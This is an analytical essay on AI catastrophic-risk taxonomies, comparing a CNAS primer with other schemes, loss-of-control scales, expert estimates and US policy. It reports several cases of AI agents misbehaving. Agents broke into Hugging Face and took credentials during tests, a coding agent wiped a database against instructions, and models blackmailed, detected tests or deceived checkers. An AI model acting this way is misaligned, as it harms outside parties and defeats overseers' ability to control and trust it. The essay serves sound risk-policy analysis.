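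The incident supports the claim about combinations better than it supports the assumption about a race. OpenAI had left out the safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and it does not attribute that decision to competition in its account. OpenAI does report that its new controls have brought significant costs and delays, which is the trade-off the race model assumes.

How an incident is classified can depend heavily on the investigation, as Anthropic's case shows. The company at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. When it later blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, much of the explanation moved from the third dimension to the second. The remedy changed too, because checking an internet connection does not correct a model's recklessness.

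The four dimensions are so broad that almost any accident would fit them, so a good fit afterward is weak evidence for the taxonomy. A harder test is whether it would have helped OpenAI in June. The primer's table lists specification gaming, loss of control, emergent behavior and deficient safety cultures, all of which turned out to matter, but it doesn't show which to check first or how one could make another worse.

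### Adding order and feedback

Chin's pathway modeling gives the order in which the dimensions combine. For each of six risks, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them. Chin also describes each risk by seven attributes, such as whether someone intends the harm, whether it involves one agent or many, and whether the causes follow a simple sequence.

In this taxonomy, a cyberattack is intentional, involves a single agent and follows a simple sequence of events. By contrast, nobody intended the break-in at Hugging Face, many agents took part, and their messages kept changing one another's behavior. Chin warns that each pathway is only one example of how a risk might unfold. An analyst who relied on the cyberattack pathway would have watched for criminals and spies and overlooked the company's own tests.

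A simple sequence also leaves out feedback. Suppose that one country raises its military alert by one step, its rival responds by a fraction *r* of that, the first country responds to the response by the same fraction, and so on. The total rise on both sides is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the total rise is 2 steps. If *r* is 0.9, it is 10 steps, and if *r* is 1 or more, the rise has no limit. AI that made both sides react more strongly could therefore turn a minor alarm into a crisis, even if it worked as its designers intended.

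Safety engineers can analyze such loops using the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) and a related technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed both, and they treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as an operator or a manager, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a mental picture of how the process works, and an accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every component functions correctly.

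*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to AI. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the loops of command and feedback. Next, the analyst looks for ways that control could become unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too briefly. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

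The method explains OpenAI's incident more precisely than the four dimensions do. The necessary feedback existed in late May but did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, so they misunderstood what the agents were doing. They repaired the service, but the tests did not stop for long enough. The Patriot failure of 1991 had a similar cause. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists had a fix for the timing error but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

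Barrett and colleagues also explain how controls can weaken while nothing goes wrong. A company or government that has merely been lucky may take a period without accidents as proof that its precautions were unnecessary, and relax them. Officials can look for this before an accident by auditing the controls regularly and reviewing them whenever the system changes. The primer's entry on engineering memory describes much the same decline but includes no procedure for detecting it.

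The version that Barrett and colleagues developed covers a human controlling a system that is already operating. They leave teams of agents, model training, and the regulators above a company for later work. The first two, but not the regulators, were central to what happened at OpenAI. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that no such method is certain to find every hazard.

### Expert estimates of the risks

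Neither method gives probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts for them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study, published on June 3, drew on 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). In July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* linked the study to the OpenAI incident.

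The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

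| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, as things are | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

False or misleading information also ranked among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe as things are. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half with "pragmatic" precautions, the largest proportional drop in the table. This fits the idea that conditions are a good place to intervene. However, the researchers did not define "pragmatic" precisely, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

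The study's definition of catastrophe is looser than the primer's. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a loss of more than $100 billion. By some estimates the Los Angeles fires of 2025 cost more than that, but they were not a catastrophe in the primer's sense. The percentages would presumably be lower under the primer's definition.

The experts' estimates may also be too high because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with a good record do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though that was for a far worse event, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. But the experts answered before the incidents of 2026, which might have raised their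 estimates.

Combining these percentages into an overall risk requires knowing how the risks are related. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as things are. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated but did not ask about joint probabilities, so their results cannot be used to test the primer's claim about combinations. Researchers could test it by asking experts how likely a technical failure is to cause a catastrophe when developers are racing and when they are not.

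## Where misalignment, accidents and misuse fall in the taxonomy

Drexel and Withers sort risks by where they arise, whereas most other schemes sort by who or what causes the harm. Their primer does not list misalignment, weapons and cyberattacks as separate risks. The Delphi study did, so its experts could rate misalignment separately from the other two.

Misuse has no dimension of its own in the taxonomy. A terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a pathogen falls under dangerous capabilities, a hacker tricking a model into misbehaving falls under adversarial attacks, and a criminal downloading a model and removing its safeguards falls under release and proliferation. Each of these issues is in a different dimension. Accidents fall under the second and third dimensions, in entries ranging from calibration to tight coupling. The second dimension also has one entry for misalignment and specification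 gaming, and another for loss of control.

### Schemes that sort by cause

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed a third perspective, "structure", which covers the incentives and conditions that push people toward risky choices.

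One can tell the categories apart by imagining a change in a single party's behavior. Taking away a malicious person's motive or access would prevent much misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent many accidents. A structural risk stays about the same whichever party changes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

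The center's main example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

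*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks under four headings. Malicious use is intentional. The danger of an "AI race" comes from the surrounding environment, because competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents caused by the complexity of AI and of the organizations developing it. "Rogue AIs" are systems that people fail to control for reasons internal to the AI, such as a flawed objective, goals that drift over time, or a tendency to seek power or deceive. Misalignment therefore makes up most of one of the four headings, but is part of just one of the primer's 22 entries.

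Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, grouping together risks that call for similar remedies. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

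The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and the report covers two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

### The same examples in five schemes

Four examples show how much the schemes differ. In the first, a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. In the second, a targeting program labels a bus full of civilians as a military truck, and the operator approves the strike. In the third, a company wants an AI agent to make its deliveries punctual, but the agent learns to make the delivery records look punctual instead. In the fourth, a developer skips two weeks of testing to release a model before a competitor does.

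| Scheme | Terrorist with a chatbot | Misidentified target | Model with the wrong objective | Rushed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Dangerous capabilities | Robustness, calibration, automation bias | Alignment and specification gaming | Competitive pressures, deficient safety cultures |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risks | Rogue AIs | AI race |
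| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment | Structural risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions (reliability) | Malfunctions (loss of control only if nobody can regain control) | No category; an obstacle to managing risk |

The terrorist counts as misuse under all four cause-based schemes. The schemes differ most on the model with the wrong objective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who wrote before chatbots or AI agents were in wide use, treat it as an ordinary accident, but the two groups who wrote later about very capable AI give it its own heading.

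Some of the placements are debatable. If an army fielded the targeting program in a hurry to keep up with an enemy, Hendrycks and colleagues could put the strike under the AI race. The operator's excessive trust and the machine's error fall into different categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats automation bias as a systemic risk to human autonomy. They also fall under different dimensions in the primer.

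The rushed release is harder to place because the developer may have been negligent. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) suggested that negligent but unintended harm lies between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. By that standard, the release is structural if the competitor would have released an equally untested model anyway, and negligent if the developer could have made everyone safer by waiting.

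The primer avoids this argument because it lists both competitive pressure and a poor safety culture, and an official can look for both. It also covers a case that the DeepMind definitions miss. Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment as harms that go against the developer's intent, so neither term applies if a government builds a model to attack its neighbors and the model does so. Under the primer's taxonomy, that model still has a dangerous capability, whatever its developer intended. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas leave gaps.

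### One weakness, several causes

The best argument for the primer's approach is that one weakness can lead to several kinds of harm. An image classifier that has learned a shortcut may fail when conditions change, and an enemy who discovers the shortcut can deliberately make the classifier fail.

Sorting failures by cause can lead an institution to undervalue a remedy that addresses several causes. Suppose a government office lets an AI agent make payments of any size, and one bad payment would cost $10 million. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that a thief hijacks the agent, a 3 percent chance that it makes an ordinary error, and a 1 percent chance that it has learned the wrong objective and overpays. A spending limit would prevent all three and cost $400,000 a year. A security team that considered only theft would calculate an expected annual loss of $200,000 and reject the limit,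 as would a safety team that considered only errors and calculated $300,000. The total expected loss is $600,000 a year, so the limit is worth the money.

Officials can also act on a weakness without determining what went on inside the model. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew. Anthropic's revised explanation of its models' break-ins would probably move the incidents from mistakes to misalignment under that scheme, but the unintended internet connection was a weakness under either explanation.

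A government agency has little influence over what a terrorist wants or how a foreign company trains its models, but much more over which networks its own systems can reach and how its staff check those systems' output. Even for loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes three features of a system's surroundings: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. A model with access to cloud computing might be able to set up copies of itself, whereas a customer-service chatbot without that access could not. These factors fit under the primer's third dimension.

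Drexel and Withers, however, follow only half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's advice. Their fourth dimension covers how incentives shape AI, as in the Uber crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were equally concerned with how AI changes incentives, which they illustrate with the railways of 1914. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped cause the First World War.

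A modern version concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. None of the primer's 22 issues clearly covers this risk. The primer could list submarine tracking as a dangerous capability, but the danger would come from the second country's reaction, even if the first country never used the capability.

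### Why intent matters

An attacker searches for weaknesses that ordinary users would meet only by accident. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one prompt in a million. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of meeting a failure. An attacker who uses a program to try three million different prompts has about a 95 percent chance, if each prompt has the same small chance of working, and can then reuse or sell the one that worked. An engineer who measured only the failure rate, which is the same in both cases, would badly underestimate the danger from attack.

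Intent also affects who should respond. Police can arrest a terrorist, and governments can sometimes deter a hostile state by threatening to retaliate, but neither arrest nor deterrence helps with a miscalibrated sensor. A counterterrorism official using the primer's table would have to collect the relevant entries from three dimensions, each of which also includes problems that other agencies are responsible for.

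The primer's categories can also hide conflicts between remedies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want could be a better tool for someone who wants to do harm. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that preventing misuse of an aligned system will also require robustness, controls on the AI and, especially, good governance.

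A reader is more likely to ask whether a remedy for misuse makes misalignment worse, or the reverse, when the two have separate headings. A developer who makes progress on alignment could also make the model's dangerous capabilities easier for criminals to direct, but the primer's table doesn't link the two entries.

### When the system resists correction

Another possibility, besides accidents and attacks, is that a misaligned system works against the people trying to correct it, as CNAS (2026) later argued in *Off Target*. Shah and colleagues propose treating such a system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may be a spy, by restricting its access and monitoring its actions even after training meant to align it.

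An extra safety check helps far less when a system, unlike a cracked pipe, can respond to inspection. Suppose that two independent checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults. Together they miss 1 percent, and a third check of the same quality reduces that to 0.1 percent. Now suppose that half of all dangerous models recognize when they are being checked and behave well until the check ends. Two checks then miss about 50.5 percent of the dangerous models, and a third reduces that only to about 50.05 percent.

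Adding checks is the right approach to most of the technical issues the primer lists, and an official reading the list would have no reason to treat alignment differently. Drexel and Withers include loss of control, but they don't identify a system that resists correction as a separate kind of adversary.

Shah and colleagues think the difference is important enough to leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that testing and other standard engineering practices can greatly reduce mistakes, and have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

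Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident about that record and think humanity has avoided nuclear war more by luck than by wisdom. They describe how American warships used small depth charges to try to force a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The submarine's crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on the other Soviet submarines in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

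Shah and colleagues disagree with the primer partly because they are concerned with events that would significantly harm humanity, a higher bar than a catastrophe for one country. A financial meltdown or a mistaken missile launch could meet the primer's definition without meeting theirs. Accidents may therefore deserve more attention from an American official than from a laboratory concerned with harm to humanity as a whole.

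Drexel and Withers could keep their four dimensions and still record what these rival schemes record by adding attributes like Chin's. If the primer's table had one column for who intends the harm and another for whether the system resists correction, officials could look up a risk by weakness or by cause.

### Where the existential line falls

The primer's distinction between catastrophic and existential risk also affects how it ranks misalignment. Most writers who give misalignment its own heading do so largely because of its worst possible outcome, in which AI systems permanently escape control and people can never recover. CNAS leaves existential risks outside the primer's main subject, and without that outcome, misalignment looks much more like the other technical faults.

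Drexel and Withers include loss of control in their table. But they divide events by how they end, and a single process can start on one side of that line and finish on the other. If an AI system has copied itself to a few outside computers, engineers might remove it in an afternoon, or it might be the start of something nobody can stop, and officials might not know which for weeks.

Researchers also disagree about how bad a situation must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compare two influential definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report counts only situations with no clear path to regaining control. One incident, in which a coding agent wiped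 a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything, arguably meets the European definition but not the report's.

### A scale based on damage

Stix and colleagues respond by dividing loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

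To see where existing scenarios fell, they reviewed 130 publications. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction. The others included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a major war. They placed each on a scale from 0 to 100:

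Position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in damage raises an event's score by about 7 points. An event that costs $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That line is based on the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set $1 billion as the threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national event, and is adjusted for inflation.

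The estimates for the 12 scenarios start at $30 billion, or 71 on the scale, so none is small enough to count as a deviation. But officials have seen only small incidents, so the scenarios offer little help to someone who needs to know what the early stages of a large loss of control would look like.

The middle category is also so broad that the largest bounded event could do nearly 400,000 times as much damage as the smallest. It would include many disasters, every catastrophe in the primer's sense, and even a worldwide catastrophe short of extinction. The primer's scale is more useful in this range because it distinguishes a crisis that regional authorities can handle from one that requires the whole state.

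Stix and colleagues present their scale as a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they use the same dollar estimate for both, because published scenarios rarely include enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The graph cannot distinguish an intense but brief crisis from a slow one that nobody can end, although that difference matters most for deciding whether control has been lost for good. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may be an imperfect measure and invite others to improve the method.

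Stix and colleagues' practical advice, however, supports the primer. They focus on where people deploy a system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do, because researchers understand so little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They also name two possible triggers, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and warn that malfunctions could still occur if researchers solved alignment completely. That is a good reason to list loss of control separately from alignment, as Drexel and Withers do.

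### A scale based on warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 report instead uses a scale based on evidence that control is weakening, much as intelligence agencies track signs of an approaching attack. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behavior.

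| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
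| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm on a large scale |

The scale also marks the point beyond which people can no longer return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. The institute takes no position on the current level.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face five months later is hard to classify on both scales. On Apollo's it was a deviation, since the damage was presumably far below $1.4 billion. On the institute's scale it could be Level 1, because the agents were being tested and customers were not using them. But they took credentials and data from a real company, and measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4. The scale has no rule for a test that affects outside systems. Two competent analysts could therefore report very different levels, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to coordinate an emergency response.

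Both scales also have trouble with slow changes. The institute cites computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but most of its indicators describe the AI's behavior rather than a decline in human oversight. Stix and colleagues leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their scale because they consider it too uncertain. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and Barrett and colleagues include both among their concerns.

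The primer has only one entry on loss of control, but other risks it lists are also relevant. Through automation bias, deskilling and enfeeblement, people can give up control without the AI resisting them. The primer lists these risks under integration into complex systems, so readers have to make the connection to gradual loss of control themselves.

### Nearness and priority

Drexel and Withers have a reply to the complaint that they rank misalignment too low. They consider other AI catastrophes nearer and more familiar than extinction, though they don't call extinction impossible, and they point out that experts disagree sharply about it. An official with a limited budget and a legal duty to prevent bioterrorism has good reason to start with that threat.

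The intended readers seem to take danger at this level seriously. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report on the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of more than 100 practitioners. A majority of them worried about an "AI-caused catastrophe", which need not mean extinction.

Familiarity is a poor guide to a risk's importance, though. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) distinguishes existing risks that AI makes worse, such as weapons proliferation, from new risks that AI systems themselves may present. Takeover by a misaligned AI is a new risk, so analysts who favor variants of known dangers will always give it less weight. Relying on past events has a similar effect. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, draws on more than 200 real incidents. These are a sound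 basis for preventing similar harms, but no record of past harm includes a permanent loss of control.

Another objection concerns the size of the possible loss. A $200 billion catastrophe with a 10 percent chance would have an expected loss of $20 billion. At Apollo's figure of $550 trillion for extinction, a takeover with only a 0.1 percent chance would have an expected loss of $550 billion. The takeover's expected loss would remain larger unless its chance were below about 1 in 27,500. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national priority.

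Critics of this reasoning can answer that the ranking depends on whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows how to tell which. They can add that a large expected loss justifies spending only if the spending would reduce it. These are fair objections to ranking the two risks by expected loss, but they don't justify ignoring the larger one, especially when restricting what an AI system can access would reduce both.

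The claim about nearness was reasonable in June 2024 but is weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, still held that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in its strict sense. The agent break-ins of summer 2026 make the danger look less remote, but they do not prove that AI systems now have those capabilities, since OpenAI could still stop its models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading alongside the evaluation of AI systems in general.

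Officials also have to judge how near a danger is against how long it takes to prepare for it. If researchers need five years to develop a reliable way to stop a system that resists, and such systems arrive in three, officials who wait until the danger is close will be at least two years late.

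## What the primer recommends and whether it fits the diagnosis

Drexel and Withers close the primer's summary with five recommendations, which CNAS (2024) repeated in its announcement the same day. One concerns foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Recommendation | Dimension it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Companies, officials and journalists should distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential" risks | None, since it concerns public debate |
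| Federal agencies should study the risks of adding AI to high-impact domains | Integration into complex systems |
| Policymakers should support better testing of foundation models' capabilities | New capabilities |
| The government should plan for AI catastrophes abroad and make the United States more resilient | Conditions of development, but only social resilience |
| The United States and its allies should establish international measures to limit catastrophes | Integration, mainly in military systems |

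The advice about terms is sensible and requires few resources, but it is hard to follow. CNAS's own announcement refers to "the risks from existential AI", which applies "existential" to the AI instead of the risk. The announcement also states that catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones, a stronger claim than Drexel and Withers make in the summary.

Having agencies study the risks makes sense given the primer's view that high-risk domains had barely begun to integrate AI. Bank regulators know how much money funds have borrowed, and military officers know how long a commander has to judge a warning, so both can spot dangers that an AI laboratory would miss. Drexel and Withers wanted agencies to build on President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

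The fourth recommendation reflects the claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, whose laboratories Washington cannot regulate. It is good advice even if that claim is wrong, because resilience also helps when an accident starts in the United States. RAND gives an economic reason for similar preparations. A country's gains from AI depend on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well may help it compete.

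Internationally, Drexel and Withers suggest building on American efforts to promote responsible norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. Such norms could make an accidental exchange of fire less likely. They might also slightly ease the rivalry between governments by giving them less to fear from each other's weapons, but they don't limit how fast companies build more capable models.

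### The issues without a remedy

The recommendations, as CNAS summarizes them, include no specific remedy for ten of the 22 issues. Those ten include all six technical issues, among them alignment and loss of control, and four of the five conditions of development: competitive pressure, deficient safety cultures, underinvestment in safety research, and engineers' fading memory of past failures.

The gap is somewhat narrower in practice. An agency studying AI in nuclear command would probably notice if a system reported too much confidence in its warnings. But it could do little more than refuse to use the system or add safeguards around it. It could not apply an alignment method that did not yet exist, or make a company listen to an employee who reported a fault.

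The omission of competitive pressure is more serious, because a race can make several other failures more likely at once. Drexel and Withers may have had political reasons to avoid the subject. They present AI as indispensable to American strategy and warn officials not to fixate on worst cases at its expense. A proposal to slow American companies would have been hard to reconcile with that message.

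Testing capabilities also addresses only part of the misalignment problem. A test of hacking skill can show how much damage a model could do if it pursued a wrong objective, but not whether it has one. OpenAI's agents needed both the skill and the misdirected effort to break into Hugging Face.

### Preparing the government to respond

The 2024 primer mostly recommended that officials study and plan for particular dangers. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published seventeen months later, Egan, Michaels and Withers instead called for a government that could notice an unexpected danger, change its rules quickly and contain the damage. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes a $156,770 grant to CNAS for research of this kind, including on how to recognize early "warning shots" from AI.

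Egan and colleagues start from the problem that the government has to manage a technology built and understood mostly by private companies. They report that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing capacity, and that private owners hold almost 94 percent of that. Companies already share some information with the government voluntarily, but Egan and colleagues expect this to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open.

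For this reason, the first of its three capacities is situational awareness, meaning officials know what new models can do and what risks follow. The report recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced models, be the lead agency on AI risks and receive adequate funding. It also recommends that Congress give more protection to whistleblowers at AI companies. This would partly remedy a poor safety culture by helping warnings get out even if managers ignore them.

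The second capacity, policy agility, is the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence changes. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, so the task length had doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, if a rule took a year to write, models would be able to handle tasks nearly four times as long by the time it was finished.

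Officials could regulate earlier on the basis of forecasts, but they might then restrict something harmless. Egan and colleagues recommend preparing plans for particular scenarios and acting on them only if the evidence appears. One such plan would make information sharing and tests for dangerous capabilities mandatory if the voluntary arrangements failed. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead a working group on AI risks, which would report regularly to Congress.

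This approach depends on someone deciding in time that the evidence has appeared. A company that would lose money under the plans has an incentive to argue that it hasn't. The plans would work better if officials also agreed beforehand on what would trigger them, such as a particular test result.

The third capacity is incident response. The report recommends bringing AI companies into the government's planning for cyber incidents, holding regular exercises with them, and reviewing incidents afterward. It also recommends discussing good practice with foreign governments, including adversaries.

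The events of July 2026 suggest these proposals were useful. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. A well-rehearsed channel between AI companies and the authorities might have shortened that delay. Reviews after incidents would also help with the problem of engineering memory that the primer describes.

However, better preparation would not make a model less likely to have the wrong objective. Egan and colleagues list loss of control among the dangers, but their nine recommendations are mainly about what the government knows and how it reacts.

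### Making alignment part of the remedy

Withers returned to the subject in March 2026 with Kim and Chiu. In *Off Target*, CNAS argues that the main limit on AI's usefulness to the military and intelligence agencies is shifting from what models can do to whether people can trust them. Its recommendations therefore address the technical failures that the 2024 recommendations left out.

The primer recommends that the government hire people with expertise in alignment, because some obvious remedies can backfire. Suppose an agency rejects any model whose written reasoning reveals an intention to deceive. A developer could then train the model to stop writing such thoughts down, and it might keep deceiving people without leaving that evidence. An official who knew the research would treat the visible reasoning as a useful warning and ask what had caused it. The primer also recommends that CAISI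 add alignment to its work, including models' capacity for strategic deception and hidden communication.

Developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military and intelligence work may require a model to withhold secrets or help deceive an enemy. The model has to do these things when authorized, and only then. Staff who know only the civilian research could easily overlook this difficulty.

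The second proposal is to make tests more realistic by imitating cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which people practice attacking and defending computers. Models can increasingly detect when they are in a test, and researchers have hardly studied whether a military setting makes misbehavior more likely. The agent break-ins later that year, which also began in cybersecurity exercises, exposed a risk in this proposal. A test environment has to look real to the model while staying cut off from the real world, and its builders can fail to isolate it.

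The paper also recommends that agencies check whether their safeguards would still work if a model were misaligned.

Competition makes it hard for companies to justify moving scarce staff and computers to a problem that may be years away, so the primer proposes public funding for safety research. It names the National Science Foundation and the research agencies of the military and intelligence services as possible funders. This is the only proposal that directly addresses the underinvestment in the primer's fourth dimension. It would make some safety research less dependent on competition, though it wouldn't reduce the competition itself.

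*Catalyzing Crisis* recommends that agencies using AI for sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. One reason is that a fault in a single dominant model could affect every agency at once. Another is that agencies can use one model to check another, which works only if the checker is capable enough and has different faults from the model it checks.

Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors a year, and a checker from another developer catches 90 percent of them. Ten get through. If the checker instead comes from the same family of models and shares the faults behind 60 of the errors, it misses all 60 and 10 percent of the other 40, so 64 get through.

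Evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers differ enough to avoid sharing faults. In the 2025 blackmail tests, models from five companies misbehaved in most runs, so a second supplier would have offered little protection. But in the 2026 labeling experiment, models from other companies showed much less of the Claude models' bias. Agencies would have to test whether two models share a fault instead of assuming that buying from two companies is enough.

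A second supplier also gives an agency an alternative if it has a dispute with the first, as the government did with Anthropic in early 2026. That dispute was partly about how to handle reliability and alignment in military uses.

*Off Target* recommends research into how to verify a developer's training process when testing the finished model is not enough. A developer could, for example, publish a digital fingerprint of its training records. An inspector who saw the records later could recompute the fingerprint and detect any alteration. Proving that the training was sound without revealing trade secrets is harder, and CNAS acknowledges that this needs more work.

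These proposals fit the primer's diagnosis better than the original five do, but they rely heavily on the government's power as a customer. The government has less of that power when a company earns more from private buyers, or when the Pentagon is in a hurry to deploy a new model. The primer also accepts the race with China and argues that reliable systems will give a country an advantage in it. That may be true in the long run, but a company can still gain in the short run by skipping a test.

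### Where American policy stands

Several federal measures now resemble CNAS's recommendations, but that is not evidence that CNAS influenced them. Government officials spoke at CNAS's panel in July 2024, which shows that the primer had an audience in government, but not that it changed any policy.

The government has moved away from the precise language the primer recommends. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who uses it for both a payroll program and a hypothetical machine that could escape human control will find it harder to explain which one is dangerous.

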